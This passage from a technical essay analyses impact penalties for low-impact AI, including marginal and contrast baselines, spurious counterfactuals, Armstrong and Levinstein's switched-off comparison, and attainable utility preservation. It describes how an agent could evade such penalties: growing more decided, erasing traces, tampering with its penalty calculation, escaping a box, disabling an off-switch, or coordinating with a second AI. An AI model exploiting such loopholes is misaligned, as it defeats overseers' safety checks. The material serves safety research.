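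The repair also makes little difference for the agent with four dangerous plans, each at probability 0.2475, and one safe plan at 0.01. It raises the impact of each dangerous plan only from 0.0094, with the marginal baseline, to 0.0125, because an agent that doesn't carry out one dangerous plan will almost certainly carry out another. Dividing by 1 − p removes the agent's prediction about the plan being judged, but P(w|not a) is still an average over the remaining plans, weighted by the agent's predictions.

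Sometimes the measure is too high instead. In another of Christensen's examples, learning that a die shows a multiple of three supports "it shows a six" by 1/2. If the person is already 99% sure that the number is even, the support rises to 0.99, although part of it comes from the number being even. Similarly, if a missile launches only when an agent turns two keys, and the agent is 99% sure of turning each, each key scores 0.99. This error is less worrying in a safety measure, since it makes the agent too cautious.

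Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, raises an objection that matters more for artificial agents. A detective who suspects that a murderer fled through a forest finds the murder weapon there. With Climenhaga's figures, "the weapon is in the forest" supports the suspicion by 0.77, but "the weapon is in sector 12 of the forest" supports it by only 0.50. The more precise report includes everything in the vaguer one, so it should support the suspicion at least as strongly. It scores lower because its negation is less informative, since a weapon that isn't in sector 12 may well be in sector 13.

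An action can likewise seem to have less impact when it is described more precisely. Suppose the risky action is pressing a button, which the agent could do with any of 100 slightly different movements, all equally likely. At p = 0.99, pressing the button has a measured impact of 0.94, but pressing it with one particular movement has a measured impact of only 0.0095, because an agent that doesn't make that movement will nearly always press the button another way. Dividing by the agent's doubt barely helps, because the agent is very unsure which movement it will make, even though it is almost certain of the catastrophe.

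Programs usually choose among exact motor commands or exact strings of text, so applying the formula directly to a program's outputs could bring back almost all of the loophole. To avoid this, the designer needs a coarse graining of actions as well as worlds, so that all the ways of pressing the button count as one action.

Climenhaga concludes that the measure is not a legitimate measure of evidence, whereas Joyce thinks it and the usual measure answer different questions. Joyce's view seems more helpful for impact. The marginal comparison measures how surprising it is to learn that the action was taken. A penalty needs to measure what difference the action makes, which the contrast does as long as the alternative is sensible.

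### When the agent knows what it will do

At p = 1, the agent gives probability zero to not acting, so P(w|not a) is zero divided by zero. Christensen sets this case aside because no claim about the world should have probability 1. The case is harder to set aside for a program that knows its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If the code is deterministic, what it outputs in a given situation is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner would be certain of its own action.

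Joyce avoids this problem by using a less common version of probability theory in which P(H|not E) can have a value even if P(not E) is zero. Someone can then be certain of E and still have opinions about what would be true if they were wrong. This makes the impact of an expected action well defined, but an agent that never takes the alternative never finds out whether its opinions about that alternative are correct.

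Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly an agent can go wrong here. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

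This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If one can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then the statement is provable. Here the statement is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent had a proof of it, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can prove, by studying its own code, that a proof would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Demski and Garrabrant call the second half a spurious counterfactual, a false picture of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

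The same argument can defeat an impact penalty. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if an agent takes a risky action. The agent looks for a proof that "if I take the risky action there will be a catastrophe, and if I don't there will be one too". If it finds a proof, it concludes that the risky action has no impact and takes it. Otherwise it takes the safe action. If it found a proof, it would take the risky action and cause the catastrophe, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because its condition would be false. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, so an agent with enough time finds it and causes the catastrophe without any penalty.

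Both agents are artificial examples, and what they choose depends on how they search for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that considers short proofs first, and accepts whichever it finds, takes the $10 when its surroundings are simple. This isn't a reliable fix, because spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the surroundings become harder to predict. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to fail in exactly this way, but they use the problem to show that nobody has a good general account of what "if I acted differently" means for an agent that can reason about itself.

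### When the alternative is barely possible

A little uncertainty keeps P(not a) above zero, so the comparison is defined. But this may not solve the problem, because if an agent is almost certain to act, the few cases in which it doesn't may be very unusual.

Suppose an agent has all but decided on the risky action. It gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ to choosing not to take it after all. It also gives a probability of 10⁻⁷ to a hostile takeover, in which somebody seizes its hardware, stops the action and then has a 0.95 chance of causing a catastrophe of their own. The forecast for not acting combines the two cases:

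P(catastrophe|not a) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.01 + 10⁻⁷ × 0.95) / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.941

The risky action's impact is therefore 0.95 − 0.941, or about 0.009. It should be 0.94, because the chance of catastrophe would be 0.01 if the agent simply chose the safe action. The calculated impact is so small because 100 out of every 101 cases in which the agent doesn't take the risky action are takeovers, so the calculation mostly compares the risk of the agent causing a catastrophe with the risk of someone else causing one.

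In general, if c is the probability of not acting by choice and h is the probability of a takeover, the measured impact is

0.94 × c / (c + h)

The fraction c/(c + h) has replaced the factor 1 − p. With h fixed at 10⁻⁷, the results are:

| Probability of not acting by choice | Forecast of catastrophe if the agent doesn't act | Measured impact of risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.010 | 0.940 |
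| 10⁻⁵ | 0.019 | 0.931 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.865 | 0.085 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.941 | 0.009 |

The repair is still a large improvement, since the impact in the last row would be less than a billionth with the marginal baseline. An agent that estimated p by running 1,000 copies of itself would still assign a probability of about one in a thousand to acting otherwise, which is enough for the penalty to work almost perfectly. The repair fails only when the agent's chance of changing its mind is comparable to or smaller than the chance of something strange stopping it. A deterministic agent that understands its own code could easily be in that position.

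The table also shows why Christensen's guarantee doesn't apply. As the agent makes up its mind, the chance of its choosing otherwise falls while the chance of a takeover stays the same. P(catastrophe|not a) therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.94 without any change in what either action would do. An agent that wanted a smaller penalty could still get one by becoming more decided, but it would have to be far more decided than under the marginal baseline.

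The opposite error can also occur, with a harmless action registering a large impact. Suppose the agent is just as sure that it will water a plant, which leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.01, and that only a takeover or a very unlikely change of mind would stop it. The forecast for not watering is again 0.941, so watering the plant registers an impact of 0.931, a hundred times that of the risky action. Adding "who controls the hardware" to the list of variables doesn't help, because both actions would then register about 0.99.

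Decision theorists call the general form of this difficulty the cosmic-ray problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had disturbed its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. They conclude that conditional forecasts cause trouble even without division by zero, because such forecasts include whatever might have caused the action, and those causes have nothing to do with what the action would achieve.

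A version with numbers appears in the discussion of *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post by Abram Demski. An agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, and a cosmic-ray hit costs another 1,000. Demski sets the chance of a hit at one in a million and the chance of deliberately trying the right path at one in a billion. Going right would therefore be a sign of a hit, so the right path looks as if it were worth −1,010. Demski and Garrabrant comment that an agent that always goes left for this reason has gone wrong, even though left is the better path.

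An absurd belief about an action one doesn't take is often harmless. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*, Demski imagines a person who knows that they will take the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. The belief is silly, but the person still gets the $10. An impact penalty, however, uses the untaken action as the baseline for scoring the action the agent does take, so a silly belief about the untaken action changes that score.

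Demski's post also argues for using conditional probabilities anyway. If what an agent expects from an action differs from what it expects conditional on taking that action, someone can offer it bets, before and during the decision, that it will accept but that together guarantee a loss. However, the argument has little force for very rare actions, because the possible loss shrinks with the action's probability. In the cosmic-ray example, the loss is 0.9 millionths of a unit. An agent would therefore lose almost nothing by ignoring takeovers when it imagined not acting, though the designer would still have to tell it which causes to ignore.

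### Forced randomisation

A designer could instead keep ordinary reasons for not acting from becoming too rare. Suppose a random-number generator overrides the agent's choice with probability ε and makes it take the other action. An agent set on the risky action then has at least an ε chance of taking the safe one. If overrides are independent of takeovers and anything else that affects the outcome, they work as well as choices for measuring impact, and ε can replace c in the table. To measure at least 99% of the true impact, ε must be about a hundred times the chance of a takeover, which is 10⁻⁵ here. Such a small rate would hardly interfere with the agent's work.

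The override must be independent of whatever else is happening. If it fires more often when the hardware is overheating or under attack, inaction again becomes a sign of trouble. The agent must also be unable to predict the override. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes an agent that works out whether a random override is about to occur. Some actions then have probability zero again, and the original problem returns. An agent that can read the random number generator's seed could predict the override in this way.

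Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure it will take an action takes a different one, making its prediction wrong. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, another of Demski's posts, sets the threshold at a probability of 1 − ε and describes a case in which even forced randomisation fails. A perfect predictor shows an agent a full box only if it has foreseen that the agent will not take a second box. An agent that sees the full box can therefore infer what it will do, including the result of any random override, and must give the other action probability zero.

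Forced randomisation works much less well with the marginal baseline. It keeps p at or below 1 − ε, so the measured impact of the risky action is always at least 0.94 × ε. For the penalty on the risky action to outweigh its advantage of 0.9 under u, μ has to be above 0.96/ε, which is about 957 at ε = 0.001. With the contrast between acting and not acting, a μ of 0.96 is enough, so the marginal baseline requires a μ that is larger by a factor of 1/ε.

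Such a large μ penalizes everything the agent doesn't expect to do, except the exempt action. Any other unexpected action that shifted the probability of some trivial variable by just 0.0011 would incur a penalty of more than 1, the most the agent could gain from its goal. The agent could then respond to a surprise only by taking the exempt action, even when it needed to do something else.

Randomisation is also dangerous because the override sometimes makes a safe agent take the risky action. At ε = 0.001, the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 decisions is 63%. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if there were one. The designer could allow the override only to cancel actions. This would remove the danger wherever stopping is safe, but stopping isn't safe for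 an autopilot in the middle of a landing.

A random exception can also have different effects from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read character perfectly. A theft committed on a rare random impulse might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who was generally willing to steal. Similarly, if a control system has released waste into a river every night for years, cancelling one release at random would make almost no difference to the fish, so the measured impact of each release would be tiny. Yet never releasing waste would have kept the fish alive. To measure the impact of the habit, a designer would have to randomise whole policies rather than single releases.

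In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a commenter proposes making ε infinitely small, so that the alternative stays defined but the override never happens. This wouldn't help an agent with any ordinary chance of a takeover if the penalty conditions on not acting. Takeovers would account for practically all the cases where the agent doesn't act, so the measured impact of the risky action would be zero. The designer could instead condition on the override. The forecast probability of catastrophe, given that the generator cancelled the risky action and the agent took the safe one, is 0.01 however small ε is, because a takeover is no more likely when the generator fires. Garrabrant replies to the commenter that random bits which affect nothing else in the world effectively give the agent a causal counterfactual, since conditioning on them is like intervening to change what it does. A noisy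 wire that decides whether an AI is switched on applies the same idea to the whole machine.

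## Comparing the AI switched on with the AI switched off

A designer can also score the whole machine instead of its separate actions. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong imagined a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI, which will wander round an open factory making paperclips. The code travels down a wire, where a random event X either lets it through or erases it. Before this happens, the master forecasts the future for each outcome, and its penalty is the difference between the two forecasts.

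Armstrong and Levinstein drop the master. In their version, a start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is now the event that the signal gets through, and not-X leaves the AI off. The penalty is

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|not X)|

where V is a complete list of values for the variables in the coarse graining, and the maximum is over all possible lists.

The AI scores an action by replacing P(V|X) with its forecast given X and that action. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 both without the AI and if the AI takes the safe action. The risky action then has a gap of 0.94 and the safe action has a gap of zero. The self-prediction p doesn't matter, because the switched-off world has no agent whose actions need predicting. The designer also doesn't have to exempt the safe action.

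Scoring the whole machine also deals with redundant actions, such as setting off two bombs under a dam when either has a 0.95 chance of destroying it. Leaving out one bomb lowers the chance of destruction only from 0.9975 to 0.95. Switching the agent off prevents both explosions, so the comparison counts the full 0.9975 as the agent's effect. It also makes no difference how many dangerous plans the agent has, or how many ways it could press a button, because switching it off removes them all.

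### The largest gap

The maximum in this formula has a flaw that gets worse as the designer adds variables. With enough variables, every complete list of values is very improbable, with or without the AI. Suppose the coarse graining records whether the catastrophe happens and how 20 fair coins land somewhere else. The coins can land in 1,048,576 ways, so the largest gap for the risky action is 0.94 divided by that number, or less than a millionth.

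Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, since each one is another constraint that a scheming AI has to satisfy. But with this R, each independent source of uncertainty also reduces the penalty. They allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and at least two alternatives avoid the problem. Adding up all the gaps, which Armstrong considered in 2012, gives 1.88 however many coins there are. *chantiel's shortform*, by the LessWrong user chantiel, describes the proposal as comparing the variables one at a time, which gives 0.94.

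An AI with this penalty might try to restore the world it would have left alone. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post imagines a question-answering AI whose answer makes its user sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can. Armstrong's formula avoids the simplest version of this problem because it estimates each probability before subtracting. If nobody can predict which sneezes stop hurricanes, the estimated chance of a hurricane in Florida is the same with the AI on or off. But if the AI later works out what the sneeze did, the two estimates will differ, and it will have a reason to destroy Florida.

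Even a harmless AI would change the world if people saw it running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest putting it in a sealed box, mainly to hide whether it is on. Any visible difference between the world with the AI on and the world with it off should then come from the AI's decisions.

### How likely the switch should be

R doesn't depend on how likely X is, so Armstrong and Levinstein can make X almost certain. Armstrong's designs from 2012 and 2013 also make X very likely. If X had a probability of 50%, the risky action would still have an R of 0.94, but the designers couldn't use the AI half the time.

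The choice of odds can still matter if people react to them. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that after a one-in-a-million failure to switch the AI on, people would probably question their probability estimates and then try again. Either reaction would make the switched-off world a strange baseline.

In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong addresses this by adding a more ordinary way for the signal to fail. The signal first has to pass an event Y, which lets it through 99% of the time, and then X. People can't tell which of the two blocked it. If X blocks one signal in a million, a failure is about 10,000 times as likely to come from Y, so people treat it as ordinary bad luck. The AI still uses not-X as its baseline, but the people in that baseline stay calm. They also have a good reason to plan for a one-in-a-hundred failure, and might commit in advance not to try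 again immediately.

The AI has a different problem with not-X, because once it is running it can infer that X happened, which gives not-X a probability of zero. The master in the 2012 design avoids this by making both forecasts before the random event. For an AI that calculates its own penalty, Armstrong proposed in 2013 using background information from before it was switched on and forbidding it from drawing conclusions from its own existence.

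chantiel complains that the 2015 paper doesn't mention conditioning on evidence. Suppose the AI discovers an approaching asteroid after it starts. If the asteroid appears only in the forecast given X, the penalty treats the collision as an effect of the AI. The designer therefore has to let the AI add such discoveries to both forecasts, but exclude evidence that reveals whether the AI is on.

An AI that calculates R could also tamper with the calculation. For example, if the designer defined the AI's probabilities as the output of a particular box, the AI could modify the box. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that an AI committed to low impact would want its future versions to have the same commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring.

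### Other ways to compare the two worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how important it is to know X. They take a large set of utility functions U and a large set of facts F, all compatible with the AI being on or off. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, not X)|

where E is the expected value, u′ is any function in U, and S is any group of facts from F.

Suppose one of the functions counts deaths, and the AI raises the expected number from 10,000 to 950,000. On learning X, someone who knew nothing else would revise their estimate by 940,000, but someone who already knew that the catastrophe would happen might not revise it at all. R takes the maximum over every group of facts S, including the empty group, so it is at least 940,000 here. If S had to include everything the AI knew, those facts could hide the AI's impact, as in the problem of old evidence.

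The same maximum can make R far too large, as with the AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter. If F includes everyone else's vote and the effect of apricots on this voter, some group of facts in F implies that breakfast will decide the election. Given those facts, X makes an enormous difference, so the breakfast gets an enormous penalty. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep such facts out of F or use only the empty group.

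The designer also has to choose U. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having an AI pick functions that probably include what people care about, and leaving out any function that depends directly on X.

In 2012, Armstrong suggested comparing how much different facts matter. Normally, the name of the next US president matters more than the fact that a complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI plans to take over the world, the second fact matters more. A penalty could depend on how much X changes such rankings.

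Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals treats an undetectable AI as low-impact. If no trace remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably changed very little. The AI estimates how easily a much more powerful reasoner could tell, from data about the world perhaps 50 years later, whether the AI had ever been on. Such a reasoner might always succeed if it had all the data, so the measure is the share of the data, ρ, that it would need before the expected evidence favoured one answer by more than ten to one.

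An AI that had drastically changed the world would leave traces everywhere, so ρ would be small. The published formula sets R equal to ρ, but this is backwards for a penalty, because subtracting μρ would reward the AI for leaving traces. A designer could use 1 − ρ instead.

The corrected version rewards an AI for hiding what it has done, since the AI could do whatever it liked for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replies that the AI would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, make people with false memories, and replace the light that had already left Earth.

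The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't work for comparing the two worlds in full detail. Each forecast rules out every world that the other allows, so the divergence is infinite whether the AI is helpful or murderous. Coarse graining can make the divergence finite, but it can still be huge if one forecast gives some event an extremely low probability.

Arbital's article describes an impact penalty, once written on a whiteboard, whose denominator could get very close to zero. Yudkowsky reacted with alarm. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

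Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that can stay finite here, but don't choose one. The simplest adds up the squared differences between the forecasts. If no world is possible under both, the total is

Σ P(w|X)² + Σ P(w|not X)²

This measure depends only on how concentrated each forecast is. It fits the idea that a powerful AI would force the future into a narrow range, but it ignores what happens within that range. An AI that wrecked the world in one of a billion ways, chosen at random, would add almost nothing to the total.

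### Exempting the AI's message

These penalties discourage useful work as well as harm. If an AI supplies the coordinates for a laser that destroys an asteroid on its way to Earth, the worlds with and without the AI are very different. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the AI's message, O, by holding it fixed in both forecasts:

R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|not X, O)|

If the AI is off, a random generator produces the message. It has a tiny chance of producing the same coordinates, in which case the laser also hits. The rescue therefore appears in both forecasts and adds nothing to R.

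The original loophole works the same way, because an effect doesn't count as a change if the baseline already includes its cause. The agent's confidence puts its action into the marginal baseline, whereas here the designer deliberately includes the message. This exempts all the message's consequences from the penalty, including harmful ones. If O contains the recipe for a plague and somebody follows it, the plague appears in both forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that O can be very dangerous. The penalty still applies to anything else the AI does, such as escaping from its box.

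Short messages are safer because they leave less room for hidden instructions. They also make the comparison more sensible because a random generator is more likely to produce them. It would produce a given 100-byte message only about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts, so almost any other explanation for it would be more likely, including that something else had turned the AI on. After Daniel Dewey pointed out this problem, Armstrong specified in 2013 that the message in the switched-off world must come from random noise.

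Exempting the consequences of a finished task is also risky. Arbital's example is an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice that their cars are pink, but if everything that follows from the paint is exempt, the AI could use self-replicating nanomachines as paint.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a narrower exemption for an AI that gives stock-market advice. The AI's owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. R then holds this announcement, A, fixed instead of the message. The world in which the AI makes its owners rich has to resemble one in which they get rich without it. If the AI is off, a person or a chatbot in the box gives advice, so sensible advice doesn't show that the AI is on.

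The AI can raise the probability of A without a penalty, but its method may still be penalized. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw picks one if the AI is off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends an arms manufacturer and starts a war to help it. The chance of war would otherwise be 1%, and the random draw is equally likely to pick the winner in war and in peace, so P(war|not X, A) is still 0.01 and starting the war has a gap of 0.99.

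The tenfold fortune is a less reliable condition. Suppose half of the people who get that rich without an AI do so because of a war. P(war|not X, A) is then 0.5, so starting a war produces a gap of only 0.5. In effect, conditioning on A lowers the penalty for whatever usually accompanies success. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want P(A|not X) to be too low, because success would then be a strange event in the switched-off world, but the designer also has to check what normally comes with success.

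Armstrong's *High impact from low impact* describes another way to get useful work from low-impact AIs. One AI supplies the x-coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid and another supplies the y-coordinate, each assuming that the other's signal will fail. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and counts its own coordinate as low impact, but with both coordinates the laser hits and destroys the asteroid.

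A commenter noticed that this assumption could also allow serious harm. Each AI assumes a world in which the asteroid is about to hit, so it could run a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, as long as no investor wanted money back before the impact. In *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong identifies another flaw, which he calls critical. An AI could build a robot that gives the right coordinates if the other AI is off and does something else if that AI is on.

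### Outcomes that would happen anyway

The Ponzi scheme counts as low impact because the asteroid would ruin the investors anyway. This differs from the loophole for confident agents. With the marginal baseline, the penalty is (1 − p) times the true gap, where p is the agent's probability that it will act. An agent that is nearly certain to act gets a small penalty because 1 − p is small, whereas an outcome that would happen without the agent gets one because the true gap is small, however unsure the agent is about what it will do.

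| Baseline | Catastrophe depends on this AI | Catastrophe just as likely without this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, p = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Marginal, p = 0.999 | 0.00094 | 0 |
| AI switched off, any p | 0.94 | 0 |

The residents below a dam may be certain that the city will demolish it on Sunday as scheduled, but the valley would stay dry if the city cancelled the demolition. If a flood were going to burst the dam that day anyway, cancelling the demolition wouldn't save them.

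The zeros in the last column are often correct. The customer in the restaurant will eat the sushi whether or not the agent is running, so the agent shouldn't get a penalty for it. But if another AI would cause the catastrophe anyway, a penalty of zero can let both AIs cause it.

Arbital's article calls this the problem of the backup AGI (artificial general intelligence) and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Two AIs share a task, and if either stops, the other takes over. Switching off one changes almost nothing, so each has almost no measured impact. Switching off both could lower the chance of catastrophe from 0.95 to 0.01. If one random event determined whether both AIs were switched on, the penalty would reflect the full 0.94 difference, but the designer would have to know about both AIs to set this up.

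Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. The technique comes from *Utility vs Probability*, which describes how to make an AI behave as if an event had different odds without giving it a false belief. Doubling the utility of every world where the event happens has the same effect on the AI's choices as doubling the odds of the event. If worlds where the other AI runs get no weight, each AI acts as if it were alone, and its gap is 0.94 again.

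However, two low-impact AIs could aim the laser in the same way. Suppose a missile launches only if two AIs each turn a key. If each AI acts as if the other were off, turning its own key counts as having no effect, so both can turn their keys without a penalty. Indifference helps when either AI could cause the harm alone, but not when the harm requires both. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for a particular issue and say a proof that no other issues remain would be very useful.

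A single AI can have the same problem if people would respond to a failed start by switching on a replacement. Let r be the probability that they do this, and suppose the replacement would take the risky action. P(catastrophe|not X) is then 0.01 + 0.94r, so the gap for the first AI's risky action is 0.94 × (1 − r). At r = 0.99, the gap is only 0.0094.

If the replacement is an identical copy, the agent's self-prediction matters again. An agent that assigns probability p to taking the risky action should expect the copy to take it with the same probability. The gap is then

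0.94 × (1 − r × p)

If people are certain to switch on the copy, r is 1 and the gap is 0.94 × (1 − p), the same as with the marginal baseline. The switched-off world then contains a copy that takes each action with the same probability as the first agent. A confident agent can therefore still use the original loophole, even though the formula compares P(V|X) with P(V|not X).

chantiel describes a similar trap. If every such AI decides to destroy the world when someone switches it on, each can count this as low impact because its replacement would do the same. Using a different safety technique for the replacement may not help. If that technique works, chantiel argues, people could have used it from the start. If it fails, the switched-off world is a ruined one, and the penalty encourages the first AI to ruin the world too. This dilemma leaves out some options, though. People could leave the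 machine off, or the other technique could be safe but less useful.

A delay before the next attempt might not solve the problem either. Suppose people would start a replacement after three months. The first AI could build a device set to destroy the world a month after the replacement starts, expecting the replacement to build one set for the same day. The catastrophe would then appear in both forecasts. The penalty could still count the first device during the three months before the replacement starts, but only if the device would change a listed variable. chantiel suggests this kind of defence for a scenario with AI-controlled drones, by adding the number of such drones in the world to the list.

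Armstrong and Levinstein mention further switch-on attempts in a footnote and suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*. Armstrong designed this method to stop AIs from cooperating when they have no contact with each other. It subtracts from an AI's goal the value that the AI would expect if nobody had switched it on, so a paperclip maker gets no credit for paperclips that another machine would have made anyway. In the worked example, the risky action is worth 1 and the safe action 0.1. If an identical replacement is certain, the subtraction reduces both values to zero, and the AI has no reason to cause the catastrophe or to avoid it.

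### When the switch is evidence about physics

X can also be evidence about the laws of nature. In an example from chantiel, an AI starts if a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror. Learning that the photon passed slightly favours theories in which photons pass more easily, and those theories may predict other differences in the world. The forecasts given X and not-X can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

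The odds limit how large this effect can be. Learning not-X can multiply the probability of a theory by at most 1/P(not X). Even odds have the advantage of keeping this factor to at most 2. If the signal fails only once in a million attempts, the factor can be as high as a million, so a theory that the AI considered almost certainly false could dominate the baseline.

A designer could write the accepted laws of physics into the definitions of X and not-X, but chantiel thinks this could be dangerous because those laws may be slightly wrong. If the AI invented a technology that would destroy the world under the true laws but do nothing under the accepted ones, neither forecast would include that harm.

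An intervention avoids this difficulty, because setting the switch by hand gives no evidence about mirrors or photons. Armstrong later distinguished causal from evidential counterfactuals in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*. But the causal version doesn't solve the problem of replacements. People switch on another AI because the first one failed to start, so P(V|do(not X)) also includes the replacement.

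## Comparing with a fixed null action in a causal model

Setting the AI's switch by hand keeps irrelevant evidence about mirrors and photons out of the forecasts. A designer can treat single actions the same way by replacing P(w|a) with P(w|do(a)), the forecast when someone sets the agent's action by hand. This corrects the same kind of error, but a near-certain action still counts as no change unless the baseline changes too.

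### Intervention with each baseline

If an agent takes an action with probability p, forcing that action changes what the agent does only in the remaining 1 − p of cases. The probability of any event can therefore differ by at most 1 − p between P(w|do(a)) and P(w), whatever the action does and whatever hidden causes exist. Without hidden causes, the gap for the risky action is 0.94 × (1 − p), the same as with conditioning. This is why the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues vanished for a predictable agent even though it used interventions.

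The choice between conditioning and intervention is separate from the choice of baseline, so there are four combinations. Three agents show how they differ:

- A confident agent gives the risky action a probability of 0.999, and no hidden cause affects both its choice and the outcome.
- A determined agent has only a 10⁻⁹ chance of changing its mind about the risky action and a 10⁻⁷ chance of a hostile takeover that would stop it, as in the earlier example.
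- An alarm agent presses a fire alarm on exactly those days when there is a fire, which is one day in a hundred. The listed variable is whether there is a fire.

| Measure | Confident agent | Determined agent | Alarm agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, marginal baseline | 0.00094 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.99 |
| Intervention, marginal baseline | 0.00094 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Conditioning, contrast baseline | 0.94 | 0.009 | 1 |
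| Intervention, contrast baseline | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Correct value | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

Only intervention with a contrast baseline gives the right result for all three agents. For the confident agent, changing the baseline is enough, and switching to intervention has no effect. For the alarm agent, switching to intervention is enough, and changing the baseline has no effect, because the error is attributing the fire to the alarm, which has nothing to do with confidence. The determined agent needs both changes, because the marginal baseline misses the catastrophe when the agent is confident, and conditioning misses it because of the takeovers.

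Intervention also requires the designer to name one alternative action, usually a null action. "Not taking the risky action" covers everything else the agent might do, and a causal model can't set an action to "something else". Averaging over the other actions would again weight them by the agent's own predictions. If the safe action is the null action, each of four dangerous plans has a gap of 0.94, however likely the other plans are, and so does each of the hundred movements that press the same button.

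### Measures that use a null action

Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as one with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The simplest measure compares the values of a list of variables after the agent acts with the values they would have if it did nothing. In that comparison, the inaction baseline is the case where the agent has done nothing since the start. The stepwise baseline is the case where the agent has behaved as it really did until now and does nothing in place of its latest action.

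Relative reachability measures lost options instead of changed variables. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if the trip takes time and the designer discounts delays. The penalty is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a room has two vases, each intact or broken, and ten squares where the agent can stand. That gives 40 states. If delays don't count, breaking one vase puts 20 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

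Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the agent's real goal or anything people care about. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, null)|

with one term for each auxiliary goal. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch for free, since staying on makes it better at nearly everything.

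The sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, used a more concrete unit, the impact of signalling a small device to make one paperclip. The designer could then set an impact budget in multiples of that unit.

### Why self-prediction doesn't enter

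The AUP penalty depends on the state, the action, the auxiliary goals and the model of how the world responds, but not on how likely the agent is to take the action. Suppose the safe action is the null action, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if there is no catastrophe. Q is 0.05 for the risky action and 0.99 for the null action, so the risky action's penalty before scaling is 0.94 at every p. The relative reachability penalty also doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take the action.

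This depends on how the agent is assumed to act at later steps. Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from then on, and other versions as if it will do nothing. The loophole would return if the agent were instead assumed to follow its own policy. Suppose the agent can take the risky action now or one step later, and would take it at the later step with probability p. Doing nothing now would then lead to a catastrophe with probability 0.01 + 0.94p, so taking the risky action now would have a gap of only 0.94 × (1 − p). If the agent were almost certain to take the action at the later step, this gap would be close to zero.

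Turner informally describes impact as a change in beliefs about how well one can get what one wants. Taken literally, this account has the same loophole, because an agent that correctly foresees its own rise to power never revises those beliefs as it gains power. The AUP formula avoids this by comparing the action with the null action instead of with the agent's earlier expectation.

Predictability can still cause errors in practice, because a learner that stops exploring too early may have a bad estimate of Q(s, null), and so a bad baseline. The learning agents in *Conservative Agency* explored at random for 4,000 episodes and made occasional random moves in the remaining 2,000.

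### Gridworld tests

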